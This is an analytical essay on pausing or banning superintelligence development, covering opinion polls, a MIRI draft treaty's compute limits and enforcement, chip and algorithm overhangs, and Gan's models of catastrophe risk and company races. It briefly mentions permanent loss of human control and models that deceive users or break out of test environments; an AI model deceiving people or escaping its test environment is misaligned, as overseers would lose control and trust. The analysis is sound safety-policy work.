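AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, and there were more than 50,000 by the time of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. They included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, and Prince Harry and Meghan. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's national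 security adviser Susan Rice, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

Such a range of supporters makes it hard to dismiss the statement as the view of one party or one circle of researchers. But the statement is short, so its supporters could still disagree about almost everything a ban would involve.

### What the public thinks of the pace

Americans consistently tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. Sixty-four percent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27 percent called the pace "about right" and 8 percent "too slow"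 (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

The events of the summer seem to have changed few minds. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63 percent held that view, while 16 percent were not sure and only 2 percent thought progress was too slow.

The gap between the parties varies more. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A few months earlier, YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans held much the same view. President Trump's attacks on calls for a slowdown may have widened the gap, but the two pollsters asked different questions, so comparing their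 results can't establish that.

Rivalry with China matters less to the public than to politicians. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, while slightly under half wanted the same for competing with China. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. The question's wording favors caution, since few people would say they oppose being careful, and it offers no middle option.

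People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to ban superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned, found that 64 percent did not want "superhuman AI" developed under current conditions. That includes the 30 percent who said nobody should ever develop it. The rest would allow it once developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Only 16 percent wanted development to proceed in the normal course of business or as quickly as possible.

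Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI, including the view of many researchers that it could follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. The description mentioned "enormous benefits" as well as "extreme risks", but it gave people a reason for alarm that many would not have had beforehand. Respondents could also support more than one policy. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe, so more than a third must have supported both.

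The statement's second condition is therefore far from being met, at least in the United States. But these polls are much better evidence of support for slowing down than for a permanent stop, and none of the pollsters asked whether people would accept the enforcement that a worldwide ban needs.

### What a treaty would stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes what that enforcement could involve. Its draft treaty, written at MIRI, defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition to keep AI well below that level among members and non-members.

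The draft limits the total number of calculations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. With Astra, for example, OpenAI tightened its security only after seeing early evidence of dangerous hacking abilities.

| Type of training | Total calculations (FLOP) | Rule |
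|---|---|---|
| New model | Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ | Banned, apart from specific exemptions |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released before Scher and colleagues wrote, took about three times as much computation to train as the ban would allow. People could keep using existing models, and regulators could exempt safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

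Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a facility open to inspectors. A smaller set would be too slow to matter. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the limit of 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

The draft also bans research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think limits on computation would soon fail without this ban. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations now would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. One breakthrough could make that happen much sooner. The transformer,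 the design behind modern language models, saved about two years' worth of computation.

Part of the draft may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could automate much of AI research, because after that point inspectors would have to control what existing models do as well as the training of new ones. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously good enough to require this. Since then AI has become a large part of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. A treaty signed now would probably have to include more intrusive inspections than the draft describes or shut down some of the best current models.

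### Why the halt would be long

The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues think five years of restrictions might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. Before the restrictions end, they would want alignment researchers to have a years-long record of success and to agree on methods that work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single project, under worldwide supervision, to build superintelligence. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

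They address several ways in which a shorter or milder halt might suffice:

- **Stopping later.** Developers could overshoot the danger level without knowing it. Chips would also have spread further by then, and governments might have built secret data centres.
- **Letting AI solve alignment.** Early AGI might be unable to solve the problem quickly, and people might be unable to control it. Scher and colleagues accept that this could work with far more caution than companies now show, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.
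- **Building defences.** Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be much cheaper to use than to stop. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers could have better AI for a while.

The reply about stopping later is the most convincing of these, because the past year's change shows how quickly a workable treaty could become harder to write. The reply about automated alignment is weaker because, although it gives good reasons to doubt that automated alignment will work, the treaty's success is doubtful too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a treaty doesn't exist, and that secret projects or countries outside the coalition could defeat it.

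### The price of a ban

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would deprive the world of useful AI, impose losses on industry and markets, and end America's technological lead. The greatest harm could be the deaths that better AI would have prevented. They would try to reduce these deaths by encouraging specialised AI for medicine and science, but if Barnett is right that most cures will depend on general-purpose AI, that exemption would save relatively few lives.

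The ban could also outlast the danger. Loosening it would require both the United States and China to agree, so either could keep it in force for reasons unrelated to safety. This requirement protects the ban against short-term pressure, as Scher and colleagues note, but it also makes it more likely that a temporary ban would become permanent, as Bostrom fears.

Enforcement could involve American and Chinese officials interviewing AI researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors inside organisations. Governments would have to punish forbidden research, and a footnote suggests they might consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity. The draft cites American laws on nuclear secrets as a precedent, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether those laws violate freedom of speech when they cover ideas that private citizens develop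 themselves.

If credible evidence showed that a country was trying to build superintelligence, members could, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb its data centres, even if it had never joined the treaty. Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but countries outside the treaty would have made no such promise, and some might have nuclear weapons. The United States or China could veto a special inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on routine monitoring and its own spies.

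Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule, because between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This answers critics who expect alignment to succeed, but it has little force for anyone who shares MIRI's view that nobody would control a superintelligence built with today's methods. For them, the case for accepting these powers depends on the danger of extinction and on whether anything less drastic could reduce it enough.

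## Whether delay makes AI safer or more dangerous

Pacing and a treaty would both have serious downsides, but supporters of both believe extra time would make AI safer. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, argues that extra time would help even if AI does most of the safety research, because how long the AI had to do it would still matter. He thinks people who accept that survival might require slowing down, but still reject restraint, are in effect saying that in that case "our plan is to die".

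This is a good argument for being able to slow down, but it doesn't show that any particular delay would help. Carlsmith worries that a poorly planned delay could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. Other critics expect delay to make AI more dangerous, or to prevent it from ever being finished.

### Chips and methods that pile up

Bostrom warns that a pause could create an overhang of unused chips and methods. If companies keep installing chips while barred from training better models, they could advance very quickly once the pause ends. Safety researchers would then have less time at each new level of capability than without a pause, and the rest of society would have less time to adapt.

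In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company whose computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, its takeoff period lasts 18 months. If the company pauses for a year just before that period begins, it resumes with four times as many chips, and its research runs twice as fast. By Gan's formulas, the takeoff period would shrink to about 11 months, so the year's pause would delay the end of takeoff by only about five months.

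The company could avoid this by using fewer chips for research when it resumes. In the same scenario, it normally devotes half its computing power to capability research. After a year's pause, it could follow its old path exactly, a year late, by devoting only an eighth of its computing power to that research. The rest could serve customers or go to safety research. The overhang objection is therefore strong against a pause that ends all at once, but weak against a pause followed by pacing. However, somebody would have to keep enforcing the limit after the pause officially ended, when companies would be most eager to catch up.

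Better methods are harder to restrict than chips. Carlsmith points out that research on algorithms is difficult to monitor, so any chips that escape the rules can do more as the methods improve. At the rate of improvement cited in the MIRI draft, a hidden data centre could do the work of one three times its size after a year and 27 times its size after three years. A pause would probably slow this research too, but nobody knows by how much. For a long pause, an overhang of methods is a more serious problem than an overhang of chips, which inspectors can count.

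### Studying models that don't exist yet

Another objection is that safety research depends on the progress that a pause would stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to think so, although they oppose racing. Researchers can't easily tell whether a result from a weak model will hold for a much stronger one, so they need to study strong models. Strong models can also do some of the research themselves. If safety work can advance only as fast as capabilities do, a delay would slow both and do little to make AI safer.

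Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that faster development still gives researchers less time with each model, so they will have learned less by the time AI reaches any dangerous level. This holds if researchers could still learn more from a model when its successor appears. That seems likely at present, since Perez says safety teams have to work hard to keep up.

The objection is stronger against a long halt. Researchers would eventually run out of useful things to learn from existing models, and Amodei thinks there was little to learn from the models of 2023. The best point to stop therefore depends on how much researchers can still learn from the current models, and making progress within each stage is more valuable than waiting longer at a stage where they have nothing useful left to learn.

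Some preparations don't depend on stronger models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention keeping AI away from malicious users, reaching an agreement between China and the United States, and preventing competition from gradually shifting power to machines. Legislatures and diplomats can't speed up just because AI research does, so they would benefit from a slower pace even if alignment research didn't.

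### If the money leaves

The overhang objection assumes that companies would keep buying chips during a pause, but wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that they would stop. The post attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-run improvement in chips, and to rising investment. Investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so it could collapse during a pause and be very hard to restart, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress. In wolajacy's words, "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little funding or interest.

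An AI winter would delay the benefits of AI, but it would not make AI itself more dangerous. It would give safety researchers more time, although many of them work for AI companies and might lose funding too. The prediction of an AI winter also conflicts with the overhang objection, because chips can't pile up if nobody is buying them. An overhang is more likely in a short pause. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports, citing a company filing, that Anthropic buys most of its computing power under multi-year commitments, so deliveries would continue for a while. A collapse is more likely in a long pause, when those commitments run out.

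How far investment fell would also depend on what companies could still sell. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause in which a company moves its staff from capability research to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. That company would still have revenue and could get more use out of its existing models. Some investors would leave anyway, because they invested expecting much stronger models.

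Even a complete collapse would not stop progress for good. If Moore's law alone drove growth, available computing power would double about every two years, instead of every six months as in Gan's scenario. Barnett's argument about deaths during a delay implies that this slowdown would be terrible for someone hoping that AI will cure them. It would matter much less to someone who cares mainly about later generations.

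### Limits that never lift

wolajacy's deeper fear is that humanity would never build superintelligence, which the post calls "a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk". It turns the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book around: if no one builds it, everyone dies. Everyone alive today would die of something eventually, though humanity might continue, so whether this is really comparable to extinction depends on how much future generations count.

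Suppose a permanent ban on frontier AI development would be about as bad as extinction. A pause would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than it raised the chance of a permanent ban. For example, a pause that cut the risk of extinction from 20 percent to 10 percent would be worthwhile even if it brought a 5 percent chance of a permanent ban. The disagreement is therefore about how much a pause would change each probability, and fear of a permanent ban isn't enough to settle it.

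Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long halt is unlikely. She compares people who worry about one to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations will have good reason to return to it, and they will be as capable of making that decision as people are now.

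This is a convincing answer to the idea that people would simply lose interest, but it is less convincing when a restart needs the consent of governments that benefit from the ban. That would be the case under the MIRI draft, where the United States and China could each block any loosening. Carlsmith argues that a treaty that only stops progress, which he calls "red-lighting", is easier to design than one that also lets safety research continue and approves new systems once they are safe enough. Approval would require international bodies to evaluate the systems, and he doubts they could do this without sharing algorithms and other secrets. Governments could agree to stop first and work out the rest later, but they would then have a ban without an agreed way to end it.

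A plan for a pause can also include conditions for resuming. Under Irving's proposal, a company that pauses alone resumes training if others don't follow. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations with China. If these fail and China seems determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they can without losing. Both plans would make a permanent halt unlikely, but rivals who know the conditions can wait for the pause to end.

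### The danger of running a model and of building the next one

None of these arguments establishes how much safer a given delay would make AI. Simple models compare the risk of launching AI with the risk of waiting. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) gives an example in which the risk of launching falls by 10 percent a year, while other causes have a 0.1 percent chance each year of wiping out humanity. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk of launching has fallen to about 1 percent. At that point, another year of waiting would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, which only offsets that year's risk of extinction from other causes.

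In Binder's model the danger of waiting comes from outside AI. Gan's model adds the danger from AI systems that already exist, which can make waiting much riskier. The hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of F] × e^(−S)

Here F is AI capability, running from 0, when AI can fully automate coding, to 1, when AI beats top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control.

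The first term, h(F), is the danger of running a model. This danger grows with every month that people use the model, because the model has more chances to act against them. The second term is the danger of building a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A company that moves through the levels at half the speed faces half as much of this second danger each month, but for twice as many months, so the total is the same. Gan compares the two terms to mountain climbing, where each day spent high on the mountain is risky and so is each stretch of the climb.

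S is safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers by the same proportion. In Gan's main scenario, a month of ordinary safety research adds about 0.086 to S. A year adds 1.03, which lowers the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been, since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36.

Gan adds up the monthly hazards over the takeoff period and converts the total to a probability. At full speed, the scenario's total is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a company pauses for a year at the start and then follows the same path, safety knowledge cuts that total to 0.493, and the danger of running the existing model during the pause adds 0.018. The new total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

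Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk, so this result isn't evidence that a pause would do so. The AI Futures Project had guessed that strict government limits on each company's risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 40 percent. Gan treated those limits as equivalent to a year's pause and worked backwards to the productivity figure of 0.086. Most of his other inputs are judgments or assumptions too.

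| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Chance of catastrophe after a year's pause | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment about strict risk limits, reinterpreted by Gan |
| Growth in computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption, close to the recent growth in Anthropic's spending |
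| Use of computing power at full speed | 50% capability research, 5% safety, 45% customers | Gan's assumption |
| Share of the danger that comes from running models | Half | Gan's assumption |

The 75 percent is much higher than most estimates. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, though not for exactly the same event, so he treats 75 percent as the upper end of a range and repeats some calculations with 25 percent. The model is useful for showing which assumptions matter, and the assumption about how productive safety research is matters more than almost any other.

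### When safety research achieves little

The next table applies Gan's formula to a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff period. Safety research gets its usual 5 percent of computing power, the number of chips doesn't grow during the pause, and the risk at full speed is always 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research | Later hazard that remains after a year | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
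| None | 100% | 76% |
| A quarter of Gan's figure | 77% | 67% |
| Half of Gan's figure | 60% | 57% |
| Gan's figure | 36% | 40% |
| Twice Gan's figure | 13% | 17% |

If safety research achieves nothing, the pause slightly raises the risk, because people spend another year with a somewhat dangerous model. The increase is small only because the first model in the takeoff period is fairly safe. A general slowdown is worse, since it also prolongs the time spent with the most dangerous models. In one of Gan's examples, limiting research computing stretches the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making researchers use models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes late, when models are most dangerous.

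*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the same model to study competition between companies. In this model, delay adds danger at every pace if nobody learns anything about safety, so even perfectly coordinated companies would have no reason to slow down. Beyond a certain point, more productive safety research also makes an extra month of delay less valuable, because little danger is left to remove. Bostrom's optimal delays follow the same pattern and are longest when safety work makes moderate progress.

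An overhang can even lower the risk in this model. Suppose the number of chips keeps growing during a year's pause at the start, and safety research again achieves nothing. The company then moves through the later levels faster and spends less time with dangerous models, so the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk instead, because the company spends the pause with a much more dangerous model.

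This result depends on assuming that building a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed. Gan acknowledges that the risk could rise if moving twice as fast were more than twice as dangerous per month. That seems likely, since hurried companies test less and governments have less time to react. Gan's model leaves out much of what worries people about an overhang, so its reassuring result deserves little weight.

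### How much safety a year could buy

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to limit the monthly hazard and to delay development by no more than a year. His limit allows a total hazard of about 5 percent a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be 57 times as hazardous as the limit allows, so safety research would have to halve the hazard nearly six times. If every chip were used for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.

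The takeoff period could last at most 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, even spending all 30 months on safety research would not be enough, and no set of rules would let a regulator keep both promises.

Gan describes one policy that would keep them if productivity is at least 69 percent of his figure. The company would spend a year using all its chips for safety research. It would then repeat its full-speed development path with an eighth of its chips and leave the rest on safety. This would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Gan estimates that customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

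Customers would receive nothing for the first two and a half years, though the overall loss sounds modest. A company without revenue for that long would struggle to keep buying chips, yet Gan assumes that its computing power would keep doubling every six months, so wolajacy's worry about investment is a serious objection here. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a milder version is possible, with seven and a half months of pure safety research followed by a takeoff period in which customers get 39 percent of the chips. This would reduce five-year services by 4.1 percent and also leave a risk of 8 percent.

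In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan considers giving safety research more chips without any delay. Customers lose services worth about two months of what they would normally receive during the takeoff period, and the company does most of the extra safety work early. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent in the less alarming scenario. Slowing capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point for the same loss of services. So in the model, much of the benefit people hope to gain from delay could come from moving chips to safety research at the current pace.

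Time still has some value of its own, because a slower pace gives knowledge longer to build up. Each unit of chips moved to safety removes 25 percent more danger when it comes from capability research than when it comes from customers. Whether that is worth the delay depends mainly on how many of the chips customers could use once takeoff ended. If they could use most of them, finishing sooner would be valuable, and taking chips from customers now would sacrifice less than taking them from research. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73 percent of its computing spending goes to something other than paying customers. By Gan's estimate, with that much going to research, taking the chips from capability research would sacrifice less.

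Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the chips for safety speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If safety research is short of good ideas or skilled people, time could be more useful than these results suggest.

The delays now under discussion are much shorter than a year. In late November 2026, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI that automates nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day waiting period that Anthropic has committed to try would delay it by about four weeks if the requirement stayed in force throughout the takeoff period. Postponing pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks would gain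 only two or three days if other research continued. At Gan's assumed productivity, four extra months of ordinary safety research would lower a 75 percent risk to about 63 percent at best.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because nobody is a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. Gan's formula gives this mixed support. It implies that cutting the risk from 75 percent to 10 percent would take a pause of nearly three years with ordinary safety research, but only about 15 months if the idle research chips were also used for safety. If safety research is half as productive, those figures become more than six years and two and a half years. The formula is consistent with both Amodei's hope for a year or two and Lifland's call for many years, depending on how productive safety research is, which nobody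 has measured.

### What is known about the productivity of safety research

Gan says that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. Measuring this would be hard because the catastrophe has never happened. Researchers can measure how often a model deceives its users or breaks out of a test environment, but they don't know how closely those rates track the chance of losing control of a much stronger system.

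The best recent evidence that safety research can make quick progress is Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which AI agents far outperformed two human researchers. But the experiment covered only one research problem, scored automatically, and success on that problem might lower the chance of catastrophe a great deal or hardly at all. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

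Gan's results depend heavily on how well safety knowledge transfers to stronger models. He normally assumes that everything researchers learn from today's models will keep protecting people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value by the end of the takeoff period, the policy that starts with a year of pure safety research can no longer keep both promises, even at his assumed productivity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect current lessons to fail on the first superintelligent system. In Gan's terms, they believe nearly all the knowledge will lose its value when people most need it. If they are right, waiting at today's level would achieve little. But their treaty would give researchers years to look for methods that carry over, so they must think such methods are possible.

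In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that most current alignment techniques, and most methods for safely using a model that might be misaligned, should work only up to a certain level of capability. That fits the result from April. It is a reason to value research on whether methods transfer to more capable models over further improvements to methods that work only on today's models.

OpenAI's behaviour in the summer of 2026 is evidence about whether companies use a delay for safety at all. The company devoted chips to safety tests after the Hugging Face incident, but it later gave other models most of the chips it took from Astra. Its earlier record is worse. In 2023 it promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that it broke this promise before disbanding the research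 team in 2024.

In Gan's model, the value of a pause depends heavily on how the time is used. If all the chips serve customers during the pause, people learn about safety at half the usual speed. If the chips from capability research go to safety research instead, people learn more than twice as fast as usual. The second kind of pause is therefore worth roughly four times as much per month, mostly because of a rule about how the chips are used. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, since safety and capability research can look much alike and sometimes help each other.

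There is reasonable evidence that safety researchers can solve some problems quickly, but little evidence about how much danger this removes. That uncertainty is a reason to slow down in a way that would be worthwhile even if safety research is not very productive, by starting while models are still fairly safe and moving chips to safety research. It is also a reason to measure whether safety methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next. If the methods repeatedly failed to carry over, more time for the same kind of research would be worth much less than Amodei hopes.

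### When a month is worth most

In Gan's main scenario, the best time to pause is at the very start of the takeoff period. Waiting then carries little risk because the current model is fairly safe, and anything researchers learn protects people from all later models. The first month of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points with ordinary safety research, or about six if the chips used for capability research go to safety research instead.

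The value of another month of delay falls as models improve and turns negative at month 15.9 of 18. By then the existing model is so dangerous that another month with it adds more risk than the extra knowledge removes. Moving the research chips to safety work postpones that point only to month 16.7.

Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later relies on safety research becoming much more productive once researchers have a nearly finished system. Gan tests a milder version of this assumption, in which productivity triples over the takeoff period. The table shows the results for a single 12-month pause in which chips are moved from capability research to safety research.

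| Productivity by the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting for better models before pausing helps noticeably only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge loses much of its value. Even then, pausing at the best time lowers the risk by only three points more than pausing immediately. A larger jump in productivity, like the one Bostrom imagines, could strengthen the case for a later pause. But in these examples, pausing too early is only slightly worse than pausing at the best time, while pausing too late can be worse than not pausing at all.

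The claim that a pause late in the takeoff period is worth little depends on the questionable assumption that the danger ends when AI surpasses top experts. Gan assumes this because such an AI, if people still controlled it, could help them align its successors. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the greatest danger begins at that point. If the danger does continue, knowledge gained late in the takeoff period would keep protecting people afterwards, so a late pause could be worthwhile.

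The model also begins only when AI can fully automate coding, so it can't be used to compare a pause today with one in a year. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023, that researchers had too little to study, is weaker now, as he says.

Waiting for clear proof of danger would be risky even if the best moment to delay were fairly late. In Gan's scenario, capability takes 15 months to reach the halfway point and only three more to cover the second half. Three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. After the halfway point, less than a month remains in which an ordinary delay would still lower the risk.

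## Whether one company can slow down alone

Company heads who think delay would make AI safer hesitate to slow down alone. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and is one of several recent papers that use game theory to explain why companies keep going when they would rather stop together.

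A company that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of finishing earlier but bears only part of the extra danger, because a catastrophe would also ruin its rivals and everyone else. If it slows down alone, it gives up that benefit and removes only the danger from its own work.

### The first formal model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, so taking more precautions slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

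A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the first team as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

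s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals, when they hate losing more, and when skill matters less. The table shows the chance of disaster from this formula and the two that Armstrong and colleagues derive for better-informed teams.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
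|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The result depends on each team choosing only once. A team that learns a rival is close behind can only cut its precautions, because it can't propose that both slow down or check whether the rival has. In models where companies can watch and respond to each other, information can improve safety.

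### The prize and the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan applies similar reasoning to three identical companies in the takeoff period. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research and devotes 5 percent to safety. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a prize worth half the industry's total value, and finishing early improves a company's odds of winning. A company one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance, compared with one in three if all three are tied.

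Apart from the effect on danger, finishing a month earlier raises a company's expected payoff by 2.75 percent, of which 2.5 percentage points come from better odds of winning the prize and 0.25 from getting the money sooner. A company that waits a month alone removes only a third of the danger that all three companies would remove by waiting together. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would lower the total hazard by at least 0.0825, three times 0.0275.

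Under a common rule the three companies finish together, so none of them loses the prize by waiting. They should then accept another month's delay if it lowers the total hazard by just 0.0025. A company deciding alone would need a reduction 33 times as large, and this difference produces very different races.

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
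|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each also counts its rivals' losses | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but finishing early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that delays them by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan attributes 65 percent of the 69-percentage-point gap between a race and a common rule to the prize. This figure averages two calculations. Removing the prize first eliminates 63 points, while making companies count their rivals' losses first eliminates 42 and leaves 27 for the prize. The results differ because the two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the losses gives three times as much weight to every private reason to hurry. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead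 of 75, the prize's share falls to 44 percent and the shared danger matters more.

Gan assumed that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research, then worked out how strongly the prize would have to reward speed to make that their best choice. He didn't measure how much a head start is worth, so the model gives a possible explanation for a race this fast, but no evidence that the real prize is so large.

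The 69-month figure also deserves little weight. At the growth rate Gan assumes, companies would end that period with about 2,900 times the computing power they started with, while hardly using it to improve their models. Investors would probably not pay for that. A rule that allows a year's delay is easier to imagine, and it still lowers the risk from 75 percent to 47 percent.

If every company had to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, the three companies would raise their research share to the remaining 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on research would lower the risk to about 4 percent. Gan concludes that safety audits without a limit on speed, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, can reduce the danger but won't slow the race.

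### More companies

With two companies instead of three, each uses only 11 percent of its computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five, each uses 95 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. An extra competitor gives each company another rival to take the prize from, and each company then causes a smaller part of the total danger.

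These figures exaggerate how sensitive real companies are to the number of rivals. A company that spent 95 percent of its computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety would have nothing left to sell, and Gan's payoffs leave out the revenue it would lose during the takeoff period. He also assumes that adding a company doesn't add danger by itself. If each new company does bring its own danger, companies may slow down in response, but total risk still rises in every case he calculates, from one company to five.

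### What one company's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one of the three companies to a lower research share and lets the other two choose theirs.

| Research share of the company that holds back | Its rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | If all three use its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A company that adopts a limit alone achieves less than a third of what the same limit would achieve if it covered every company. Gan's formulas imply that, at the lowest share, the company's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth. A company that cares only about its own value would therefore refuse the limit.

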